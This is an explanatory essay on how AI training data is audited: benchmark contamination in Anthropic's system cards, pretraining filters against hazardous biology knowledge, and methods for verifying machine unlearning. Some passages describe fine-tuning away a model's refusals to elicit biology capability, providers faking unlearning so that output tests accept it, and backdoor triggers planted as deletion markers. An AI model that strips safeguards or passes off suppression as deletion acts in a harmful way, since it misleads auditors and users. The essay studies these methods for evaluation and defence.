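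In the card, Anthropic concedes some effect. As it put flagged problems back, Opus 4.6's score fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged problems were therefore harder than average for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of them. In one case, though, Mythos Preview apparently did not need the answer it had memorized. It worked out, built and tested its own solution before finishing with exact copies of the gold patch's helper functions.

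### Can a lead survive the filter if it comes from memorization?

The argument depends on how many memorized problems the filter misses. In an invented example, an old model solves 400 of 500 problems, and a new model solves the same 400 plus 50 that it has memorized, which gives it a 10-point lead. A perfect filter would remove those 50 and erase the lead. A useless filter that removed a tenth of the problems at random would, on average, leave 45 of the 50 among the remaining 450, so the lead would stay at about 10 points. A lead that barely changes after filtering could therefore reflect either real gains or a bad filter.

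Code in *anthropic-error*, by the GitHub user kmdupr33, simulates a case in between. An imaginary Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of 500 problems, and each problem gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. An imaginary Mythos then solves about half of the problems that Opus failed, and the memorization scores of those problems rise by a random amount, as if Mythos had memorized their answers. Under these assumptions, about a third of the extra successes would pass Anthropic's filter if it were set at 0.7, and Mythos's lead would fall from 10 points to about 4.5.

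The simulation shows that a surviving lead doesn't rule out memorization, but it doesn't reproduce Anthropic's result. At a threshold of 0.3, the simulated lead would be less than 1 point, whereas Anthropic reports a substantial lead at all thresholds, apart from noise where fewer than about 30 problems remain. Memorization could explain the real pattern only if the filter were considerably worse than the simulated one.

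The published figures show a lead of 13.1 points on Verified, or about 65 problems. The filter removes at most 15% of the benchmark, leaving at least 425 problems, and the lead on those is at least 9.6 points, or about 41 problems. By this rough estimate, memorization could account for the entire lead only if the filter missed about 60% or more of the memorized problems that produced it.

That is a high miss rate for copied code, but it is quite possible for the kind of memory that OpenAI describes. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the patch itself, and the result need not resemble the gold patch. Because the tests require that name, the filter might treat it as something any correct solution would contain. Anthropic screened for reproduction, but a remembered detail can influence the result even when the model does not reproduce the patch.

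Other evidence favors Anthropic, which reports similar gains on internal coding benchmarks that were not in any training data. Mythos Preview also scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The Olympiad tests proofs, not code, and two of the three models that graded the answers were Anthropic's own, but the gap is too large to dismiss. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public benchmark results, finds Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of recent AI progress on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The larger lead on that public coding benchmark could come from memorization or from a particular strength in coding.

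Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how many points of the lead on Verified came from memorization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments are partly compatible, because a benchmark can be too contaminated to measure small differences between leading models and still show a large improvement.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Anthropic could check the filter most directly by testing it on known contamination. It could fine-tune a model on the gold patches for a random half of the problems, find the problems that the model solves only because of this, and count how many the filter flags. If the filter flagged nine out of ten, the conclusion about Mythos Preview would be hard to dispute, but if it flagged only three, the lead that remains after filtering would mean little. The planted leak should include release notes and discussions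 as well as patches, since a model can learn the required details from any of these.

Researchers could test the scores by comparing both models on new problems, taken from fixes made to the same software projects after both models' training data ended. If Mythos Preview led by 13 points on the old problems and 12 on the new ones, memorization would explain little of its lead. A fall to 4 points would mean that memorization explained much of it, provided that the new problems were as hard as the old ones and their tests as fair.

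A developer could also measure the influence of the leaked material by excluding it from the next training run for a random selection of problems. This would add little to the cost of a run that was already planned. However, later versions of the software can include the same fix as the gold patch, so the developer would have to exclude whole projects instead of just the patches. The original SWE-bench used only 12 projects, which is a small number to randomize.

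### Rewritten questions and an omitted benchmark

Where new questions are hard to find, developers can alter existing ones. CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic filtered the benchmark's images out of its training data, but a search of the pretraining corpus for distinctive answers confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were present as text. To test whether this text influenced scores, Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

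A model that relied on memorized answers should do worse on the new versions. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better. Anthropic concludes that contamination is unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

The result rules out a large effect more convincingly than a small one. All three models scored higher on the rewritten questions, which suggests that those questions were slightly easier or clearer, and this could hide a benefit from memorization. Suppose a model with no exposure to CharXiv gained 6 points on the new versions and Mythos Preview gained only 2. The 4-point difference would be evidence of memorization, even though both scores rose. It would therefore be useful to test a model known to be clean. The sample is also small. With 100 questions and an accuracy of about 86%, the standard error of a single score is around 3.5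 points. A model that has learned a chart from the original paper may also have an advantage on both versions of a question, so the test mainly detects memorized answers.

Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images that also appear in exams and textbooks and on quiz sites. It found a large fraction of the images in its training data. Few of the questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty, and testing only those few would have given a biased picture, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the card. Anthropic had established that both benchmarks were present in its training data, but it published a score only for the one whose influence it could test.

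### Later system cards

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still includes SWE-bench Verified, on which Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. It refers readers to the April card for memorization screening. But the April filter examined patches written by earlier models, so its results cannot show how much Mythos 5 had memorized. The June card also reports a CharXiv score of 88.9% without tools, but no new test with rewritten questions.

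Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-bench Pro. In its April card, it wrote that the benchmark's problems had "no public ground-truth leakage", although it reported signs of memorization on the benchmark in the same card. In the June card, it described the leakage as "reduced". This is closer to what OpenAI found when it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI found some contamination, but no model that could produce a complete gold patch word for word.

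Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer has entries for SWE-bench Verified, CharXiv or MMMU-Pro, and it has no separate section on contamination. It still reports SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, the other two benchmarks on which the April filter had found signs of memorization.

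## Dangerous capabilities: what filtered data does and does not show

A benchmark score is misleading if it comes from leaked answers, because the model may fail on new questions. But a dangerous capability is real whatever text it came from, so a model that can help an attacker with virus work is dangerous even if it learned that work from the laboratory manual. A safety auditor can therefore make four findings, the last of which does not concern the training data.

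| Finding | Evidence | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The manual was in the corpus | A search under a match rule | Whether to remove it before the next training run |
| The model recites the manual | Extraction | Whether to block that text in the model's answers |
| The manual improved the model's help with virus work | Retraining without the manual | Whether removing it would make the next model safer |
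| The model can help with virus work | Direct tests of the model | Whether to release this model, and with what safeguards |

An auditor judging whether a model is safe to release needs the last finding. The other three mostly help with deciding what to change.

### Removing a whole subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can prevent a capability by removing a subject from the training data. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, which is biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what an attacker would need. Their filter has two stages:

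1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document in the corpus with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents did.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled examples, reads the remaining documents and separates the unwanted subject from ordinary biology.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included more instructional and specialist material. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, the researchers used only the first stage of the filter and deleted everything it caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in the last part. For a third, they kept the nearly half of flagged documents in the last part that the classifier judged acceptable,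 and so removed only 4.96% of that part. They replaced the removed text with repeated or approved documents so that all the models trained on the same amount.

To measure the proxy knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues started from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. The researchers made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the choices.

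The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original questions. On both stricter versions, the filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered one, and on the version without visible choices they did no better than chance. Their general ability did not suffer noticeably on exam questions in 53 subjects outside the filtered area or on tests of common sense and reading.

### How long the ignorance lasts

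Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, but the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge from it. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than merely failing to show it.

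Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the need for computing power would not stop an attacker, and expect the real difficulty to be a shortage of good training text. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. Their argument is plausible for specialist knowledge that few people can write down, but a shortage of text would not stop someone who already has the right documents.

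A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the right passage may not need the model. That is a fair reply when the answer is a fact in the passage, but it is weaker when the user needs help interpreting several papers or finding out why an experiment failed, which these questions did not test.

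The experiment has other limits. The models were small, handled only text and had no training as chat assistants, and answering multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge is very different from carrying out a real attack. Stronger fine-tuning might also have succeeded sooner. Even the stricter questions seem to measure something besides knowledge, because filtered models often scored higher after the researchers trained them on deliberately false documents about the subject. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

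O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. To explain a laboratory method, a model needs particular facts that it can learn only from the few documents containing them, whereas it can be abusive without any particular facts. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. The experiment by Tice and colleagues fits this distinction, since training on stories about misaligned AI made a model behave better after post-training.

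### A class of documents, not a single one

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is evidence that the documents the filter removes, taken as a group, influence the proxy score. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its own project, the filter went through more than 400 million documents. At the rates above, the first stage alone must have caught over 30 million. The result shows that the removed documents together taught the unfiltered model most of what it knew about the subject, but not how much each one contributed.

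As with the duplicated virus manual, removing one of these documents from the full corpus might change nothing. Adding only that document to the filtered corpus might raise the score a lot, because no other document there covers the same material. O'Brien and colleagues ran neither experiment. The group also contained a lot of ordinary biology, so the fact that the filter removed a document is not evidence that it was hazardous.

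Removing smaller groups of training data allows narrower claims about their influence. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as language models predict words. They applied four filters, the narrowest removing proteins of human-infecting viruses and the broadest removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on predicting viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, a single family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the lost performance. The average effect of a filter can therefore come mostly from a small part of what it removes. The measured effects are somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once.

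### Filtering by the word

A document filter must either delete a whole textbook chapter or keep all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. In one version, the model still reads the medical words but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those words, so the model does not read them either.

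Filtering tokens did less damage to the models' ability in biology than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, which is how many times more computing power a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown for their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with hidden tokens. The models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both kinds of filter were more effective on larger models, though the researchers warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

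They also acknowledge that their classifier finds words about medicine, while an ideal filter would find the words that make the model better at medicine. Some influential text may not look medical. Attribution scores could in principle find it, but they have done poorly at separating unsafe training examples from safe ones that resemble them.

Two newer methods keep the unwanted text in the training process. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to a network and direct most of what it learns about a subject such as virology into one of them. Switching off that module leaves a model about as weak in virology as one trained without the virology papers. When only part of the relevant text was labeled, this worked far better than filtering, which cannot remove unlabeled text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the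 corpus and then add training steps that suppress the unwanted knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as an ordinary filtered model to match an unfiltered one on medical articles. In both cases, a training log would correctly record the unwanted text as present, although each method uses that text to weaken the capability.

### What the laboratories report

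Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of pairs of models trained from scratch, with and without a filter that removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct for the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing, but sounds larger than a fall of 2.9 points. Scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly.

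The classifier that was most accurate on a set of sample documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried using it to recheck text that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. A model had written the sample documents, which probably differed from real web pages. A developer who reports only a classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that the filter reduces the capability.

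OpenAI has said less about its filters. *gpt-oss*, the model card for its open-weight models, states that the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially in biosecurity, but does not state how much they removed. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one general sentence about filtering, which mentions personal information but not hazardous biology. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) called the AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such matters. Outside auditors can rarely confirm that a filter ran, let alone identify what it missed.

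### The case for checking the corpus

Checking for presence takes little computing power. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* has about 6,000 terms, and searching documents for them doesn't require an AI model. The whole filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training. Some measures of influence require at least one more training run, and good tests of a model's biological capabilities need experts to write and grade them.

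Developers can also inspect the corpus before training and leave out hazardous text. If they discover a dangerous ability only after training, they have to rely on safeguards that fine-tuning can often undo. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that releasing the weights is acceptable.

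Filtering can also be defended as a precaution. A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a cleverer user may get more. If the dangerous knowledge was never in the training data, there should be less to find. An auditor who distrusts the available tests has good reason to want text containing that knowledge removed, even without proof that any particular document does harm.

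All of this supports checking the corpus as a precaution. It doesn't support treating a clean corpus as proof of a harmless model.

### The case for testing the model

Models can acquire abilities from text that no sensible filter would remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar when they pretrained their largest protein model without viral proteins and then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filter still made a difference.

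Users can also give a model information that its training lacked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier models did substantially better on biology tests when they could browse the web. A corpus search cannot predict what a model will do with a search engine, a database or specialist software, so auditors need to test the model with those tools.

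However, a model can score low on a capability test because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's open-weight model scored zero on one biology test for this reason, but a version that OpenAI had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, did better than human experts. The zero reflected a safeguard that others can remove. Auditors should therefore test what an open-weight model can do after someone has tried to remove its refusals, and should report which tools and how much additional training the test allowed.

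### Two models that separate the approaches

Chen and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on a corpus that contained hazardous text, which a classifier flagged and the researchers confirmed by reading samples. Yet the model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the WMDP questions. An auditor who looked only at the corpus would call the model dangerous, but the score alone would cause little alarm.

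The score is the better guide to whether to release that model, provided that further tests with tools and some fine-tuning also find little. The corpus matters more when deciding about the next model, because the same text can have a larger effect on a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues found no significant benefit from training on viral proteins for predicting mutation effects in models with up to 150 million parameters, but a clear benefit at 650 million and 3 billion. Roland and colleagues likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Keeping hazardous text because a small model learned little from it would therefore be a mistake.

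OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the opposite case. OpenAI applied its filters and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model was still good at answering written questions about biology, and it beat competing open-weight models on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It was far below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and even after fine-tuning for biology it was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. Its ability was high only compared with other open models of 2025, but an auditor who took the filtering as evidence that the model lacked biology knowledge would have been wrong.

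Wallace and colleagues tested whether reducing the biology text in the training data had made a difference by comparing the model with o4-mini, which is about as good on general benchmarks and was trained without that reduction. After similar training not to refuse requests, the two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect. They also think this may be an advantage, since an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing text.

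This comparison is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two models differ in more than their biology data, so another difference could have hidden an effect. The comparison also tests the halving of general biology text rather than the filter for hazardous material, which may also have been applied to o4-mini's data. The filter could have removed the most dangerous details while leaving the model good at everything the tests covered, or it could equally have done nothing. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a smaller pair of models with and without the filter, as Chen and colleagues did, and test both on questions close to the material it removed. Evidence that the filter works would be a reason to keep using it, but would not change the measured ability of gpt-oss-120b.

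## Verifying that a model has unlearned data

Filtering helps only if the developer does it before training. A developer who finds the virus manual in a finished model's corpus can train a new model without it, or try to alter the existing model so it behaves as if the manual had never been there. The second option, unlearning, usually takes far less computing power. Some methods use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the forget set, the data the developer wants to remove. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on text about an unwanted subject. Many methods also train on some of the remaining data so the model keeps its other abilities.

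A developer who announces that a model has unlearned the manual could mean any of four things:

- The developer ran a deletion procedure.
- Nobody can extract the manual from the model any more.
- The model matches one trained without the manual.
- The model has lost an unwanted ability, such as troubleshooting virus cultures.

Records can confirm that a procedure ran. The other three statements are about the model, and they can conflict. In the invented case of the manual and its duplicate, deleting only the manual lowered the troubleshooting score from 53% to 52%, while deleting both lowered it to 41%. A score of 52% is therefore the correct result for a request to delete only the manual, but a safety auditor who wants the troubleshooting ability removed would consider it a failure.

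*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) proposes distinguishing untraining, which removes the effect of specific examples, from unlearning, which removes the whole concept or behavior that the examples represent. In its example, a model learns to recognize shapes from data with many circles and few stars, and the forget set contains two of the circles and one star. A model retrained without the forget set still recognizes the two circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. To unlearn circles and stars, the model would have to do as badly on all of them as a model that had never trained on any circles or stars.

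If *S* is the forget set and *S*_full is every training example of the behavior, untraining aims for *A*(*D* without *S*) and unlearning aims for *A*(*D* without *S*_full). Usually nobody can list *S*_full, so an unlearning method has to generalize from the examples it receives. Untraining requires no change if the model memorized nothing from the forget set and learned the same things from other data, because the original model then already matches the retrained one.

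### The formal standard for untraining

Because two honest retraining runs can produce different weights, the standard definition compares probabilities over many runs. An unlearning procedure meets it if, for every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[ unlearned model is in *R* ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ retrained model is in *R* ] + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. *R* could be all the models that recite a page of the manual, for example, or all those with an unusually low loss on it. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical.

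Suppose a test flags 5% of retrained models. With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.001, it can flag at most 5.6% of unlearned models, so it can barely tell the two kinds of model apart. With an ε of 3, it could flag up to about 95% of unlearned models, so the guarantee hardly restricts it.

Retraining from scratch meets the standard exactly, and so does a less expensive method called SISA, which Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' outputs. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part that contained it. But the developer has to adopt this design before training, so it doesn't work for a model already trained in the ordinary way.

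### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Developers can also leave information in a model and try to keep it out of the model's answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, which eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the weights. Suppression includes output filters, standing instructions and most of the additional training called unlearning.

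Some suppression is easy to expose. If the developer has only added an instruction not to answer, or changed how the system selects words, an auditor with full access can undo the change. The underlying model has not changed and will output the information again, as *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Suppression can also come with evidence that looks like proof of deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that people who request deletion are entitled to evidence of it. They propose that the provider measure how much less probable each answer has become:

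gap = average over the answer's tokens of ( log *p*_original − log *p*_unlearned )

If the gap is large for the forget set and close to zero for other data, the provider can show that the change affected the right records. When an unlearning method doesn't produce this difference, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further until it does, aiming for a gap of at least 6. A gap of 6 makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. A large gap is evidence of a targeted change, but it doesn't show that the model matches one retrained without the records, which might have a much smaller gap.

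Their finished system drafts answers with the original model, rejects drafts with a large gap and tries again with some words blocked. It came close to a retrained model on their tests of forgetting. But the provider is still running the original weights, with the deleted records' influence intact, so this is suppression under the distinction that Bogen and colleagues draw.

### Why an honestly retrained model can fail an output test

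Removal does not guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete every document containing a phone number and retrain, and the new model might still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The only Mickey Mouse images in its training data came from personal photographs, yet it can draw the character on request.

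As a more troubling example, suppose a developer removes one patient's health records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of similar patients. Even though the deletion was complete, the model might still reveal private information by correctly guessing the first patient's illness when a user supplies that patient's age and address.

A model retrained without a text can also reproduce its exact wording, as happened with about 40% of the sequences that Liu and colleagues deleted from their corpus before retraining. An auditor who requires that the model never produce the deleted content would therefore reject some honest deletions. To check a claim of untraining, the auditor should compare the model's output with that of a retrained model. If the claim is instead that users can't obtain the content, the auditor should test whether the model produces it, and even perfect retraining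 may not be enough to prevent that.

Deleting more data would help, but the developer has to decide how much to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should remove to stop a model from drawing Spiderman. Deleting only the copyrighted images would leave photographs of people wearing Spiderman costumes for Halloween, but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue would ruin the model for other purposes.

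Later work has answered part of this critique. Triantafillou and colleagues state separate targets for removing examples and removing concepts, though they leave open how to specify every example of a concept. Bogen and colleagues also noted that methods with mathematical guarantees came almost entirely from simpler kinds of machine learning. A few such methods now cover neural networks, and researchers have begun to test them on small models. Nobody has settled which material counts as part of the concept "Spiderman", which is not a technical question.

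### Membership tests on the forget set

The most common check on unlearning is a membership test. The auditor applies it to the forget set after unlearning, and the model passes if its outputs on those texts look like its outputs on texts it never trained on. A pass is informative only if the same test could detect the forget set in the original model. Membership tests on pretraining data often do little better than guessing, so an auditor who doesn't also test the original model may credit unlearning for a pass that the original model would have gotten too.

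An unlearning procedure can fail by doing too little or too much. If models trained without the manual have a loss of about 2.40 on it, a loss of 1.10 suggests that memorized text remains. A loss of 9 would mean that the procedure overshot. An outsider could then infer that the manual had been in the training data, because a model never trained on it would not do so badly. Tiwary and colleagues found that RMU and a version of gradient ascent made models forget thoroughly but left similar signs that the data had been used in training.

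A membership test is the wrong test if the goal is to remove a dangerous ability. It might find no trace of the 50 virus papers in a forget set even though the model still uses what it learned from 500 other virus papers.

Providers also control the outputs that these tests examine. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, simulated a dishonest provider whose system gave the expected answers while the model's internal representations stayed the same. They checked image classifiers with three output tests, which used accuracy, the likelihood ratio attack and changes in the model's predictions. On average, the tests accepted 97.0% of the deceptive submissions for requests to remove a whole class of images, and 97.7% for requests to remove individual images. The most successful test still accepted 94.2%.

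The same tests rejected some honest providers. For requests to remove individual images, the likelihood ratio attack rejected 8% to 10% of models that the researchers had retrained from scratch, a higher rate than for the fake ones in this experiment.

Xue and colleagues warn of a simpler deception, in which a provider runs several verification tests and reports only the favorable results. This is possible because a model can pass one test and fail another. As in disputes over attribution, the auditor should choose the tests in advance.

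### Planted markers

A user who expects to request deletion can mark their data beforehand, usually by adding altered examples that train a backdoor with a secret trigger into the model. If the trigger still works after the provider claims to have deleted the user's data, the deletion probably failed, unless the marked data also reached the model from somewhere else.

If the trigger no longer works, the model has lost the marker, but it may have kept the genuine data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SMS* that the marked and genuine examples are separate and can respond differently to unlearning. Under approximate unlearning, accuracy falls much faster on the marked examples than on the genuine ones. Losing the marker is sound evidence that the data is gone mainly when the provider retrains from scratch, because the provider then removes both from the training set.

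*SMS* links them more closely by hiding a secret pattern, or seed, inside each genuine example. The provider trains the model to do its usual task and to encode the whole example, including the seed. Later, the user runs a detector that looks for the seed in the model's outputs. The scheme needs the provider's cooperation during training, so it assumes a provider that trains honestly but may only pretend to unlearn. A larger seed is easier for the user to detect, but also easier for the provider to notice.

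Random canaries could serve the same purpose for text. After successful untraining, a publisher's random string should no longer rank unusually high among the alternatives. As with a trigger, this result would be direct evidence only about the string.

### Comparing the procedure with retraining

The formal standard is about the distribution of models, so testing it requires many runs. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turn this into a guessing game:

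1. Choose a pool of candidate examples, pick half of them at random and train a model on that half together with the retained data.
2. Run the unlearning procedure to remove the chosen half.
3. Guess from the unlearned model which candidates it had trained on, using statistics from earlier runs with known answers. The auditor can skip uncertain cases.
4. Repeat with new random halves and count the correct guesses.

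After perfect unlearning, the model would contain no information about which half it had trained on, and about half of the guesses would be right. The smaller ε is, the less often an auditor can do much better than that. The researchers calculate the smallest ε compatible with the observed success at a 95% confidence level. This is a lower bound, so the true ε could be higher.

The experiments tested several procedures on a small image classifier and on a model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. For the classifier, they used one forget pool chosen at random and another drawn largely from different classes than the retained images.

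| Procedure | Images, random pool | Images, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retained data | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update with added noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

An ε of 142.5 would allow one probability to be about 10⁶² times the other, so it offers effectively no guarantee. The Hessian-based method had the highest bound even though it comes with a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the loss has a single bowl shape, which isn't true of neural networks. An auditor who accepted the certificate without checking this assumption would have been misled.

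Low bounds are harder to interpret. The bound of 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare means this auditor found almost nothing, but a better one might find more. Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks also had low bounds. For one, model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even with settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000. An ε that large offers almost no protection, so either the method works far better than its proof shows or the audit is too weak to detect its failures. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a much smaller gap between guarantees and bounds on simple problems with bowl-shaped losses.

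This audit needs at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each of the methods in the table. It also tests a procedure rather than a particular model. If a provider submits a sound procedure for the audit but never applies it to the deployed model, the result will be correct for the procedure but won't show whether the deployed model has unlearned the data.

An auditor who has only a few retrained models can compare their outputs with the unlearned model's, but should choose the questions carefully. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyzes methods that train the model on random answers for the forget set and then repair it with retained data. The repaired model can agree with a retrained one on all the retained data and still differ on questions that resemble the forget set. To check whether a model has unlearned the virus manual, an auditor should therefore ask about ordinary cell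 culture as well as virus work and unrelated subjects.

### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the original and unlearned models' internal activity instead of their outputs. For each image in the forget set, they measure which units become active, how far the internal representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbors are still the same, and how well it fits with other images of its class. They make the same measurements on an equal number of retained images to show how much the model has changed in general. The model passes if at least two of the four changes are larger for the forget set than chance would explain.

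For whole classes, this check rejected 99.5% of deceptive submissions and accepted 98.9% of those that came from real unlearning procedures. For individual images, it rejected 99.8% and accepted 94.9%, respectively. It also rejected most models that had unlearned the wrong data or had trained further on the forget set.

Zhou and colleagues count an acceptance as correct whenever the provider ran one of six recognized procedures, four of which only approximate retraining. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues shows how far other approximate procedures can fall short. A pass is therefore good evidence that the provider ran a procedure targeting the right images, which is the first of the four claims, but weaker evidence that the model matches a retrained one. When a provider removed only three quarters of the requested images before retraining, the check still accepted the result 84% of the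 time for whole classes and 65% for individual images. The auditor also needs both models and trustworthy access to their internal activity, and Zhou and colleagues have not tested the method on language models.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for names that language models hold internally but no longer produce. They examined 398 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Each test question referred to a forgotten author without naming them. If the model's answer also omitted the name, the researchers translated the activity in its middle layers into words and checked whether any part of the name was among the top ten. They scaled the results so that 0 matches a model trained without those authors and 1 matches the original model.

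The median score was 0.69, and the names were more accessible inside 85% of the models than inside the model trained without them. Scores varied widely by unlearning method. Of the two methods that train a model to reply that it doesn't know, one had a median of 1.00, which means it left internal access to the names unchanged, and the other had a median of 0.59. The median was 0 for NPO, which trains a model to treat the answers it should forget as bad. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise found substantial residual knowledge in models that did well on standard tests.

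A high score is evidence of suppression, but a low one does not prove removal. When Song and colleagues trained some models to lower the score directly, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after a little further training rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The score also can't be used to certify that a particular record was deleted, because its predictions of which individual facts would return were close to chance (AUC between 0.50 and 0.56).

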